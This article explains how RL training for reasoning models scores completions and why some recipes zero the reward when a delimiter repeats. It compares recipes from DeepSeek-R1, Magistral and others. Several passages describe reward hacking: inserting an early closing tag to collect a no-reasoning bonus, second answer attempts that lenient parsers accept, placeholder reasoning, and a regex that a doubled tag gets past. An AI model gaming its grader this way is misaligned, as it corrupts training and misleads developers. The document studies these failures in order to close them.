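# Zero reward for repeated format delimiters in reinforcement learning of language models, and how the rule can be gamed

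## What are format delimiters, and how is a completion rewarded?

A format delimiter is a fixed string or token that marks where one part of a language model's output begins or ends. Models that reason before they answer usually write the reasoning between two delimiters, ‹think› and ‹/think›, and put the answer after the second. Engineers train many of these models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each completion (the whole text a model generates in reply to one prompt) and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring completions more likely. The scoring program often includes a rule, called here the zero-reward rule, that gives a completion a reward of zero if it repeats a delimiter, even if its answer is correct. The rule is meant partly to keep a model from gaining reward by closing its reasoning early. Papers seldom give the rule more than a line, and researchers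 have rarely tested it alone, so most claims about its effect are based on how the training works rather than on experiments.

### One sum, from prompt to grade

Take the question of how much 5 and 4 make. It serves as a worked example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on the reasoning models of the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. The prompt holds the question and some instructions about layout. A completion in the style of that example, shortened a little, looks like this:

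| Part of the completion | Text |
|---|---|
| Opening delimiter | ‹think› |
| Reasoning block | I start with 5 and add 4, which gives 9. |
| Closing delimiter | ‹/think› |
| Answer section | The sum is `\boxed{9}`. |
| End-of-sequence token | a special token that readers never see |

The model generates the whole completion, including the delimiters, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Nothing outside the model ends the reasoning, so the closing delimiter can appear after ten words or ten thousand, and it can appear twice. The model also generates the end-of-sequence token that ends its completion, but the training software caps the length. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on which many later recipes build, DeepSeek-AI set the cap at 32,768 tokens and doubled it for roughly the last fifth of training.

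To grade the completion, a short piece of code called the parser splits it at its delimiters and extracts the answer. In this example, the parser drops everything up to the closing delimiter and reads the 9 out of the box. A checker then compares the extracted answer with the question's reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI scored its mathematics problems this way.

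Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, a documentation page for the public training library TRL, gives an example in which the reference answer is 1/3. A completion that boxes 1/3 scores 1.0, and one that boxes 1/2 scores 0.0. The checker compares the boxed answer with the reference as mathematical expressions if it can parse both, and as text if it can't. A copy of newer TRL documentation, hosted by Mintlify, includes a third completion that boxes the right fraction but never closes its reasoning. It also scores 0.0, because the fraction isn't in an answer section.

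The content of the reasoning block earns no reward directly. If a model wrote gibberish between the delimiters and then boxed the correct answer, 9, the checker would still return 1. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined reasoning patterns may limit what a model explores. As a result, a correct answer is weak evidence about the quality of the text before it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such text "an interface, not a guarantee of reasoning" and warns that a long answer may not be well reasoned.

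### Rewards that a program can check

The usual name for training on grades of this kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *SpeCal* (2026) writes the reward as

$$R(y,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{a} = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *y* is the completion, *â* the final answer extracted from it, and *a* the reference answer. The method needs questions whose answers a program can judge. DeepSeek-AI used 26,000 mathematics questions with definite answers and left out proofs, because their correctness was difficult to determine. For programming problems, a compiler and a set of test cases do the checker's job.

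The reward is a single number for a completion that may run to thousands of tokens, and it doesn't show which steps were right or wrong. The training algorithm has to spread this number over the whole completion, and how it does so matters a good deal for delimiters.

The algorithm in most of the recipes discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids that expense. It samples several completions for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the standard of comparison. A completion that scores above the average of its group becomes more likely, and a completion that scores below it becomes less likely. The advantage measures how far above or below it lies:

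$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *rᵢ* is the reward of completion *i*, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

Suppose a model attempts a harder problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.46, so each right completion has an advantage of about +1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. As *Residual Advantage* (2026) points out, a reward of zero can therefore produce a negative advantage, whose size depends on the rest of the group. If all eight completions get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group provides no direction for changing the model. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, a common precaution to avoid dividing zero by zero in that case.

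GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it for rewards on final outcomes, gives every token in a completion the same advantage, so the step in which the model added 5 and 4 gets no more credit than the word "which". The update raises the probability of each token in the completion if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a probability, and another term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

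This also applies to delimiters and the end-of-sequence token. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that, for the last token, a positive advantage raises the probability of stopping at that point. The derivation describes the loss function with the rest of the completion held fixed, and doesn't measure what a model does over a whole training run. But it shows that GRPO has no separate signal for whether the model stopped at a good moment. If the completion did better than its group, GRPO reinforces its stopping point along with everything else.

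*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traced biases in GRPO to two divisions, one by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and one by the length of the completion, and proposed a variant without either. The variant changes the size of the updates but still compares each reward with the group average, so the sign of each advantage stays the same.

### The reward of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

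In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. The prompt described the layout: reasoning between ‹think› and ‹/think›, then the answer between ‹answer› and ‹/answer›. The reward had two parts,

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Reward}_{\text{acc}} + \text{Reward}_{\text{format}}$$

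with equal weight. The accuracy reward is the checker's grade. The format reward depends only on layout, and its stated purpose was to set the reasoning apart clearly, for the sake of interpretability and later analysis.

Format and correctness each score 0 or 1, so a completion can earn 0, 1 or 2. A perfectly formatted completion with a wrong answer, such as a boxed 8 for 5+4, still earns 1 point, half the maximum.

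DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. This is strong evidence for the recipe as a whole but no evidence about the format reward in particular, because it compares the start and end of one run that used both parts throughout.

DeepSeek-AI chose not to score the reasoning tasks with a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates how good an output is, mainly because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. The company also cited the resources needed to retrain reward models and the extra complexity. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example from a different part of the project, where a learned model scored helpfulness. The reward kept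 rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. When training the later model DeepSeek-R1, the company used preference-based rewards of this sort only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

A fixed rule avoids a reward model's misjudgements, but it can still reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a model that collected the format points while failing the problem, because the scoring program, as written, rewarded format independently of correctness.

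The format reward is a form of reward shaping, which means changing or adding to the task reward to guide learning. Here the task is to get the sum right, and the point for tidy layout is an addition. DeepSeek-AI added another such reward when it trained DeepSeek-R1. Its earlier model had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so the company rewarded each completion for the share of words in the target language. Unlike most delimiter rules, this reward got its own experiment, on a smaller model. Language consistency deteriorated over training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores held steady, and coding scores dropped slightly, which DeepSeek-AI accepted for the sake of readability.

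### What later recipes kept

By September 2025, other researchers were trying to apply DeepSeek-AI's methods to existing models and to fields beyond mathematics and coding, according to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025). The two-part reward spread with these methods. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) still used the plain sum, with 0 or 1 for each part, on a model with a trillion parameters. Unlike the original, it used a language model to judge answers once the problems became too hard for rule-based matching.

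Other papers adjusted the sum of the two rewards. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) kept the total of 0, 1 or 2 but required at least 100 characters of reasoning for the format point, so that a model could not skip almost straight to the answer. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) weighted accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, which cuts the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer from half the maximum to a tenth.

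*InftyThink+* (2026) dropped the format reward, arguing that a broken layout already leaves the task reward close to zero because the parser fails and no valid answer comes out. This is persuasive for that system, which reasons in several rounds and has to parse each round before it can build the next prompt. It is less persuasive for a single completion with a lenient parser, which may still find an answer in a badly laid out text and pass it to the checker.

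Several recipes explicitly exclude repeated delimiters, which can make a response ambiguous to parse. If ‹/think› appears twice, the parser needs a rule for which one ends the reasoning, and a model might exploit whichever rule the programmer chose. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) allows each of its four tags only once in a response. *Saliency-R1* (2025) gives half of its format credit only for exactly one well-formed reasoning block and one answer block. It calls its format reward a "hard interface contract" because any malformed response disrupts the system that parses it. Both recipes withhold format credit for a repetition, while the zero-reward rule withholds the whole reward.

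Counting delimiters shows how often each one appears, but it reveals very little about the reasoning between them. Hugging Face's tests for its own format check list as valid a completion in which ‹/think› immediately follows ‹think› and an answer comes after. This completion contains no reasoning, but it would also pass the zero-reward rule because each delimiter appears once. A completion may therefore obey the rule without serving its purpose.

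## Why would a model stop reasoning early or repeat a delimiter?

The zero-reward rule is partly meant to prevent early termination, in which a model closes its reasoning block or ends its completion before doing reasoning that would have improved the answer. A repeated delimiter is only an indirect sign of early termination. A model can stop in the wrong place in three ways, and counting delimiters can detect only some of them.

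| Event | What the completion looks like | Can a repeated delimiter reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the reasoning block too soon | ‹/think› comes early, and an answer or more reasoning follows | Yes, if the model later writes ‹/think› again |
| Ending the completion too soon | The end-of-sequence token comes early, perhaps before any answer | No, because no text follows |
| Failing to stop after the answer | The model carries on, sometimes with a new question or a new reasoning block | Yes, if the extra text contains delimiters |

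A model that fails to stop after its answer can also break the rule against repeated delimiters. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives an example from Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. The prompt described a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons and then answers. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model frequently finished its answer and then began a new user turn, which broke the scoring code. Training fixed this. If the prompt had asked for reasoning delimiters, the model could have produced another pair with each invented turn.

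Tang and colleagues saw a different version of this problem in a model with 104 billion parameters. Their format reward required only a reasoning block, and the model began appending endless garbled text after its answers, so completions grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat. They fixed this by also requiring answer tags, with an end-of-sequence token after the last one. Counting delimiters would catch such text only if it included a delimiter.

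### When stopping early is right

Some problems need very little reasoning. *Beyond Token Length* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models that spend thousands of tokens adding 2 and 3. In the mathematical data that Tang and colleagues examined, 67.6% of the problems could be solved within about 4,000 tokens. They also found that completions kept getting longer during training on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt.

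Much of this reasoning text is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty on extra paragraphs, which they used as a rough count of reasoning steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 challenging mathematics problems, its average response shrank from 4,053 tokens to 1,353, and accuracy went from 91.8% to 92.0%. On the 2024 AIME, responses shrank by 70% and accuracy fell from 53.3% to 50.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

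Stopping early is a fault only if more reasoning would have changed the answer, so a short reasoning block isn't evidence of a fault. The fault is hard to see in a single completion, and detecting it requires a comparison with what the same model does when it reasons for longer.

### A charge on reasoning length

The most direct cause of early termination is a reward that penalizes length. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute to generate, so many training recipes lower the reward as completions get longer. At first, a model can get more reward by cutting unnecessary reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. After that, it can only shorten its completions by cutting reasoning that the answer depends on. This still increases the reward as long as the reduction in the length penalty is greater than the expected loss of reward from wrong answers.

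The training method ShorterBetter treats the length of the shortest correct completion among the model's own samples as ideal and penalizes longer ones. When Wu and colleagues tracked a 7-billion-parameter model under this method, accuracy on MATH-500 was stable for the first 200 steps, then fell as the outputs kept shrinking. After 600 steps the model could still shorten its outputs, and eventually its reasoning block contained only two line breaks. The method has no obvious lower limit on length, because the ideal length falls as the samples get shorter.

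The zero-reward rule would not penalize this empty block, so it does not protect against the clearest known case of a length penalty eliminating a model's reasoning.

The collapse calls for some caution because Wu and colleagues saw it in their own run of ShorterBetter, a rival to the method they were promoting. ShorterBetter also did well before it collapsed. In their main comparison, a model trained with it scored 90.4% on MATH-500 with 1,086 tokens per response, about a quarter of the original length. But a separate experiment supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the penalty on paragraphs in their own method with one on tokens, accuracy was 64.2% instead of 92.0% on MATH-500, and 66.6% instead of 89.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where responses averaged 92 tokens.

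A milder charge need not end this way. In an experiment on the side effects of length penalties, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 2,400 mathematics prompts with the reward

$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \bigl(1 - \alpha\, S(z)\bigr)$$

*z* is the number of standard deviations by which a completion's length exceeds the average for correct completions in its group, *S* is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *α* sets the strength of the length penalty. With *α* at 0.4, a correct answer always gets more than 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0, so a short wrong answer can never score higher than a long correct one.

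The researchers saw no collapse, even though they eventually cut the model's output to about 15% of its original length. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME held up, although they tested only one attempt per problem. But the model took more shortcuts. They gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one spelling mistake and asked how many mistakes it had. The original model was right in 94% of attempts and the trained one in 84%. In half of its failures, the trained model had checked the text paragraph by paragraph, while the original went word by word.

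In a code-editing task, the most compressed model often ended its answer before copying out the unchanged remainder of the code, an error that no delimiter would reveal. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed a real edit, performance recovered fully. Compression also had an apparent benefit, because when a hint changed the model's answer, its reasoning was more likely to acknowledge the hint. The researchers concluded that the penalty had no critically bad side effects. This is reassuring about moderate penalties on small models, but it provides little evidence about penalties strong enough to empty the reasoning block, because the researchers struggled to compress the model any further.

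A length cap acts as an all-or-nothing penalty, and it may affect delimiter use too. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gave zero reward to any completion longer than 16,384 tokens. It trained a version of Qwen3-4B using a second copy of the model as a judge, which scored each completion in stages against a reference solution. The stages were separated by "###", a heading mark the model already tended to put between steps. Before training, about 98.3% of completions contained at least one such mark. Afterwards, a large share contained one or none.

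In another run, without the cap, the number of marks stayed much more varied. Xiang and colleagues concluded that the cap was mainly responsible. However, that run also used a different model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cap from that of the model, and they describe the interaction as an open issue. The "###" mark separates steps and doesn't end the reasoning, so this isn't a case of early closing either. The result does show that a model's use of delimiters can change drastically during training even when no part of the reward counts them.

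### Reasoning that earns nothing

Reasoning can also get shorter without a length penalty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* derived that GRPO reinforces the stopping point of any completion that scores above its group's average. If short completions are right as often as long ones, the accuracy reward does not favor the long ones. The original form of GRPO also divides each completion's update by its length, so it reinforces each token in a short correct completion more strongly than each token in a long correct one.

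In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models that seem to have learned to stop reasoning early. Each model received a question and five candidate answers from a larger model, and had to produce the final answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.05, and anything else earned 0. The reward did not penalize length. Responses quickly became shorter at all three model sizes, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The trained models often wrote only "reasoning process here", a phrase from the prompt, in the reasoning block before giving an answer.

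Qi and colleagues suggest that the candidates had already done most of the reasoning. Their error analysis supports this. The largest model got 93.3% of GSM8K questions right, and in 87.7% of all cases it did so by copying a correct candidate. They also trained versions with no reasoning block, which, with five candidates, scored only about one percentage point lower on average across five benchmarks. This gap is a poor measure of the value of reasoning because the models that had a reasoning block often put nothing useful in it.

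In another test, they cut off the last tenth of every candidate answer, so that the model had to work out the result instead of copying it. The largest model's average accuracy fell from 56.1% to 34.5%. A version first trained on a stronger model's written-out reasoning fell only from 54.8% to 47.1%. The two were trained differently, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Still, skipping the reasoning seems to have had little effect on accuracy in the training task but to have reduced it substantially once the task changed.

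Length can collapse on harder-looking tasks as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a plain GRPO run in which the average response shrank almost to nothing by the end of training. The paper attributes this to terse answers that earned the outcome reward without any reasoning. Adding a reward for substantive reasoning steps and a length penalty kept the length stable. With the reasoning reward alone, responses grew without limit.

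In other settings, rewarding correct answers has made reasoning longer. When Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in *Logic-RL*, its average response grew from 500 tokens to 2,000 over 1,000 steps. Their algorithm and format rules differed from those of Qi and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that models keep reasoning when doing so increases their reward on the training task.

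### Copying the prompt

The phrase "reasoning process here" comes from the prompt that Qi and colleagues used, which showed the layout with that phrase as a placeholder between ‹think› and ‹/think›. They started from base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in following instructions. When ‹think› appears again, the words that followed it in the prompt are a likely continuation for such a model.

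Xie and colleagues used a similar template and saw similar behaviour. Under their early, looser rules, models repeated the original question or wrote phrases like "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. The models probably copied such phrases from the template. The phrases persist because a placeholder passes a layout check as well as real reasoning does, and if the answer is also right, GRPO reinforces the whole completion.

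Copying could also produce repeated delimiters. A model that restates its instructions inside the reasoning block may write ‹think› and ‹/think› a second time, with no attempt to shorten its reasoning. The zero-reward rule would punish this as severely as repetition that looks like a deliberate trick. It is unknown how often this happens.

### What the parser reads

The remaining cause is the scoring code. If a recipe penalizes every token before the first ‹/think›, a model can close the block immediately and do all its reasoning in the answer section, where the penalty does not apply.

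*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a similar trick in hybrid reasoning models, which decide for each question whether to reason at all. To encourage short answers, some training recipes give a higher reward for a correct answer without reasoning than for a correct answer with it. One such recipe, AutoThink, chose the reward by checking the first token of the completion. The prompt already supplied ‹think›, so if the model began with ‹/think›, the completion counted as having no reasoning.

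In one example, the model must work out how long a walk with a stop at a coffee shop takes. It writes ‹/think› immediately but then reasons anyway, often using "Wait" and "Alternatively". It then writes ‹/think› again and gives the correct answer, 204 minutes. The completion qualifies for the higher reward even though the model reasoned as usual before answering.

In AutoThink's first training stage, many completions that counted as having no reasoning probably contained long reasoning anyway. When Gan and colleagues tested a model from that stage on the 2024 AIME, these completions averaged 10,845 tokens, only about 9% fewer than the 11,976 for the others. That length is hard to explain otherwise, though the averages don't show how many of the completions contained a second ‹/think›.

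The model in this example closed its reasoning block early but didn't reason less. It moved the reasoning to where the scoring code didn't check for it. The zero-reward rule handles this case best, because the second ‹/think› made the move detectable and the rule would have cancelled the whole reward.

A parser that reads only the text after the last delimiter has a different weakness. If the problem is again the sum of 5 and 4, a model might close its reasoning, answer 8, resume reasoning, write ‹/think› a second time and answer 9. The parser finds only the 9 and gives full marks, so the model gets a second chance without a penalty for the wrong answer. A model can exploit a similar weakness in a checker that accepts any match by giving several answer boxes.

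Xie and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour under their early rules. The reward hacks they list include guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning and returning to the thinking phase after giving an answer. They responded by requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. Their list is good evidence that models do these things, but they don't report how often each hack occurred.

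A second attempt can produce a better answer if the extra reasoning is sound. But it makes the output unreliable for any software that splits it differently from the training parser. For example, a chat program that displays everything after the first ‹/think› would show the user a wrong answer, then more reasoning, and then the right one.

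## How is the zero-reward rule written?

The rule takes about a dozen lines of code. The version below assumes the DeepSeek-R1-Zero layout, which puts one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer.

```
function reward(completion, reference):
    text = completion without its final end-of-sequence token

    for tag in [‹think›, ‹/think›, ‹answer›, ‹/answer›]:
        if count(tag, text) ≠ 1:
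            return 0

    if the tags do not appear in that order:
        return 0

    if there is anything except white space before ‹think›,
       between ‹/think› and ‹answer›, or after ‹/answer›:
        return 0

    answer = the text between ‹answer› and ‹/answer›
    if answer matches reference:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The loop at the top rejects a completion with a second ‹/think›, and also one that never closes its reasoning, since a count of zero fails the test too. The function then checks the order of the tags, because a model could write ‹answer›9‹/answer› before its reasoning and each of the four tags would still appear once. The next check catches text outside the two blocks, such as the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw after their model's answers.

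The function looks at the answer only if the layout passes. An ordinary format reward has no such early exit.

The clearest published version is in *Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning models of the French company Mistral. A response must start with ‹think› and contain exactly one pair of reasoning tags. A mathematics response also needs a boxed answer after the reasoning, and a programming response needs a code block labelled with its language. If a response fails any of these conditions, it gets 0 and Mistral doesn't grade it further. If it passes, it gets 0.1, plus 0.9 for a correct answer. Mistral also subtracts up to 0.1 as a response nears the length cap, and adds 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language.

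Mistral says the format makes the answer easier to extract. Checking the layout first also saves work, because grading a program means running it on 20 tests for up to four seconds each. The count covers only the reasoning tags, so a response may contain several boxes or code blocks. The parser reads the last box or the first code block.

*Magistral* and *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* both assign 0.9 of the reward to correctness and 0.1 to format, but the second recipe simply adds the two parts. If a completion has a correct boxed answer and an extra ‹/think›, *Magistral*'s rule gives it 0, while the sum gives it at least 0.9, provided that the parser still finds the box.

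An early exit can return a negative reward instead of zero. *TongSearch-QR* (2025), a recipe for training models to reason about search queries, uses the exactly-once format check from Xie and colleagues. If the check fails, the function returns −1 without computing the rest of the reward.

### What a pattern match lets through

Many recipes check the layout with a regular expression, a compact description of the text that a program should accept. A typical one for this layout is:

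```
^‹think›.*?‹/think›\s*‹answer›.*?‹/answer›$
```

The symbols `^` and `$` mark the beginning and end of the text, `\s*` allows white space, and `.*?` stands for any characters, as few as possible. Programmers usually add a setting that lets the dot match line breaks, because reasoning runs over many lines. The pattern looks as if it allows only one block of each kind. But it accepts this completion:

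```
‹think›a‹/think› b ‹/think›‹answer›c‹/answer›
```

The matching program first tries letting the wildcard cover only "a", so that the first ‹/think› closes the reasoning. The pattern then requires ‹answer›, but the text has "b", so the program goes back and extends the wildcard until it reaches the second ‹/think›, after which the rest of the text fits. The wildcard now covers the first ‹/think› as if it were ordinary reasoning. "As few as possible" only determines which length the program tries first, and a longer stretch can still match if nothing shorter works.

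An explicit count avoids this problem, because it finds two copies of ‹/think› and the function returns 0.

The second wildcard has the same weakness. If a completion ends with ‹answer›8‹/answer›‹answer›9‹/answer›, the pattern accepts it, and the grade depends on which answer the parser extracts. A parser that searches for the shortest answer block from the left finds 8, while one that searches for the last block finds 9. A stricter pattern can prevent this by checking, before each character, that no tag begins there, but it is harder to read than four counts and easier to get wrong.

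*Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), a recipe for models that reason about images, publishes Python code for its format reward that uses the looser kind of check. The pattern requires ‹think›, then ‹/think›, then a boxed answer, and allows anything in between and afterwards. The function doesn't count the tags, so a response with several reasoning blocks can still earn the full format reward of 1.

Checking that tags are paired is also weaker than counting them. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes a format score of 1 if the reasoning tags are present and "strictly paired", and 0 otherwise. This check would reject an extra ‹/think› with no matching opening tag. It would probably accept two complete reasoning blocks, but the description is too short to be sure.

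Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, use both a pattern and counts. They trained models on clinical reasoning, and for models of the Qwen3 family the reward has three parts, each worth up to 1:

- A judge model scores the content against a list of criteria.
- A pattern match gives 1 if there is a reasoning block followed by some text, and that text does not start with another ‹think›.
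- A tag score gives 0.4 if ‹think› appears exactly once, 0.4 if ‹/think› appears exactly once, and 0.2 if the text after the reasoning is not empty and does not start with ‹think›.

The pattern doesn't allow the text after the first block to start with another ‹think›. A model that reopens its reasoning straight away therefore loses the whole pattern reward and the whole tag score, 2 points out of 3. If it writes even one word before reopening the block, the pattern accepts the output. Only the counts then reveal the second block, and the model loses 0.8 points.

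Evaluation code is often more lenient about repeated tags. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning, joins the text of all reasoning blocks because its parser has to handle output from many different models. A completion with two blocks would get 0 under Mistral's rule, but RFEval would count it as one long piece of reasoning. A benchmark with such a lenient parser therefore can't show whether training against repeated tags worked.

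### What one extra tag costs

Most recipes that penalize a repeated tag don't cancel the whole reward. One case for comparing them is a response in which the model closes its reasoning, reasons some more, closes it again and then gives the right answer.

In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on jigsaw puzzles. Their reward is an accuracy score between 0 and 1 plus a 0.5 format bonus, which requires each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. A response with an extra tag loses the bonus but can still earn the full point for accuracy. In *Saliency-R1*, format counts for half of the total reward, and a response with an extra tag loses half of the format reward, or a quarter of the maximum total.

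*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* uses a far harsher rule. A correct answer scores between 1.5 and 2, depending on how long the reasoning is, and a wrong answer scores between −1 and −0.5. A completion that repeats any of the four tags scores −2, the lowest possible score, so a correct answer with a repeated tag scores lower than a wrong answer without one.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft trained a model with 14 billion parameters. A correct answer scores between 0.5 and 1.0, with the full score for anything up to 25,600 tokens. A wrong answer scores between −1.0 and −0.5, with the shortest scoring lowest. Two faults override this score. A missing end-of-sequence token gives −0.5, and "incorrect or missing use" of the reasoning tag gives −1.0. A second ‹/think› might well count as incorrect use, but Abdin and colleagues don't specify what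 the check looks for. A separate repetition penalty applies to five-word sequences that occur more than five times, so it wouldn't catch a tag that appears twice.

Two recipes from 2026 score each part of the layout separately. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses three blocks, for what the model sees, thinks and says. Each of the six tags earns 0.5 if it appears exactly once and loses 0.5 otherwise. The right order earns 1 more point. The beginning and end each earn 0.5 if correct and lose 1 if wrong. A perfect layout scores 5. An extra ‹/think› lowers the score by 1 point, and perhaps by more for the order, depending on how strictly the code checks it. The researchers then rescale this score within each group of completions before combining it with the rewards for content, so the final penalty depends on the layout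 scores of the other completions.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Multimodal Aesthetic Agent for Photographic Reference Grading*, trained a model that edits the colours of a photograph by calling editing software. They multiply three scores, for the task, the visual quality and the format. One factor in the format score is a sum of four checks,

$$F = 0.2\,I_{\text{think}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{tool-call}} + 0.4\,I_{\text{xml}} + 0.2\,I_{\text{root}}$$

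where each *I* is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails. The first check requires exactly one pair of reasoning tags, in order, and the second requires the same of the tags around the tool call. The other two test whether the software can read the instructions inside the call. A repeated reasoning tag lowers *F* from 1.0 to 0.8, and because the scores multiply, the model loses a fifth of whatever it would have earned.

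The table applies each formula to three completions, with full marks assumed for anything not listed. It omits *Magistral*'s small terms for length and language.

| Recipe | Right answer, clean layout | Right answer, one extra ‹/think› | Wrong answer, clean layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* | 1.5 to 2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Abdin and colleagues, before weighting | 0.5 to 1.0 | −1.0 if a repeat counts as a fault | −1.0 to −0.5 |
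| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| *Saliency-R1* | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Nagar and colleagues, Qwen3 version | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Lin and colleagues | 2.0 | 1.6 | close to 0 |
| Wang, Shi and colleagues, format part only | 5.0 | 3.0 or 4.0 | 5.0 |

The last two columns show that the papers rank the same two kinds of completion differently. *Magistral* and *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* grade an answer only if its tags are correct, so a wrong answer in a clean layout scores higher than a right answer with an extra tag. *Jigsaw-R1*, *Saliency-R1* and *CLR-voyance* treat the tags as one quality among several, so the right answer still scores higher, though the extra tag reduces the margin. These formulas don't show which choice trains a better model, since that depends on how the scores compare within each group of completions.

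### Errors in the surrounding code

The rule is simple, so most mistakes probably happen in the code that prepares the text for counting. The four errors below follow from how this software works, but how often they occur in practice is unknown.

**Removing the tags before counting them.** A language model generates numbered tokens, which the training software converts to text before scoring. The conversion usually has an option to leave out special tokens, such as the end-of-sequence token and padding. In some models, each reasoning tag is also a single token. Abdin and colleagues, for example, used two of the base model's placeholder tokens as their tags. If the software lists such tokens as special, the option also deletes the tags before the rule counts them.

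If the rule requires exactly one of each tag, every completion now fails and gets 0. The engineers will notice this quickly, because all the rewards are the same and the model learns nothing. If it only forbids more than one, every completion passes, and the run looks healthy even though the check does nothing. This is a good reason to require exactly one.

Leaving every special token in place can cause the opposite problem. *Video-FLAIR* (2026), a recipe for models that answer questions about videos, allows no text outside an outer pair of tags and gives −2.0 to a completion that breaks the layout. An end marker after the last tag would count as such text and trigger the penalty, so the recipe strips special tokens from the end of the completion before applying the pattern, leaving the tags in the middle in place. A recipe that penalizes a missing end-of-sequence token, as Abdin and colleagues'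 does, has to check for the token before stripping anything. Otherwise, a completion that hit the length cap looks the same as one that finished normally.

The rule can fail if it overlooks a ‹think› tag in the prompt. Some prompts, including AutoThink's, end with ‹think› so that the model starts reasoning immediately. The completion then contains ‹/think› but no ‹think›, and a rule that expects one of each gives 0 to every correctly formatted completion. *Magistral*'s requirement that a response start with ‹think› would fail in the same way.

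An engineer can fix this by adding the missing tag to the front of the completion before counting. But if the same code later scores completions from a model whose prompt doesn't supply the tag, the model writes the tag itself, the count is 2, and correct completions get zero reward again.

Counting delimiters in the prompt and the completion together is worse. The instructions in *TongSearch-QR* already contain ‹think› twice, once where they name the reasoning tags and once in a template, so no completion could pass.

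The correct number of delimiters can also differ between models in one project. *Seeing Isn't Enough* trained five models, three of which did not produce ‹think› at all. For those three, the format reward checks only for a boxed answer.

A simple count of tags includes tags that the response only mentions. If a user asks why a program breaks at ‹/think›, a sensible answer will probably mention ‹/think›, and the mention will be counted as a second closing tag. This is likely to be rare in a set of mathematics problems and more common in programming data, where a file the model has to edit could easily contain ‹answer›.

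The simplest remedy is to remove from the training data any questions that contain the tags. Another is to count the tags by token ID instead of by matching characters. If the real ‹/think› is a single token, a quotation spelled out in ordinary characters has different IDs, and the count can ignore it. However, the model may quote the tag with the real token, and then the count can't distinguish the quotation from the real tag. And if software later splits the finished text at the characters ‹/think›, it will still cut the text at the quotation, even though the training rule did not penalize it.

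A rule that allows only one reasoning block is too strict for tasks that need several. A model that uses tools often reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. If each step has its own reasoning block, a three-step solution contains three pairs of tags, and the rule gives it 0 regardless of its quality.

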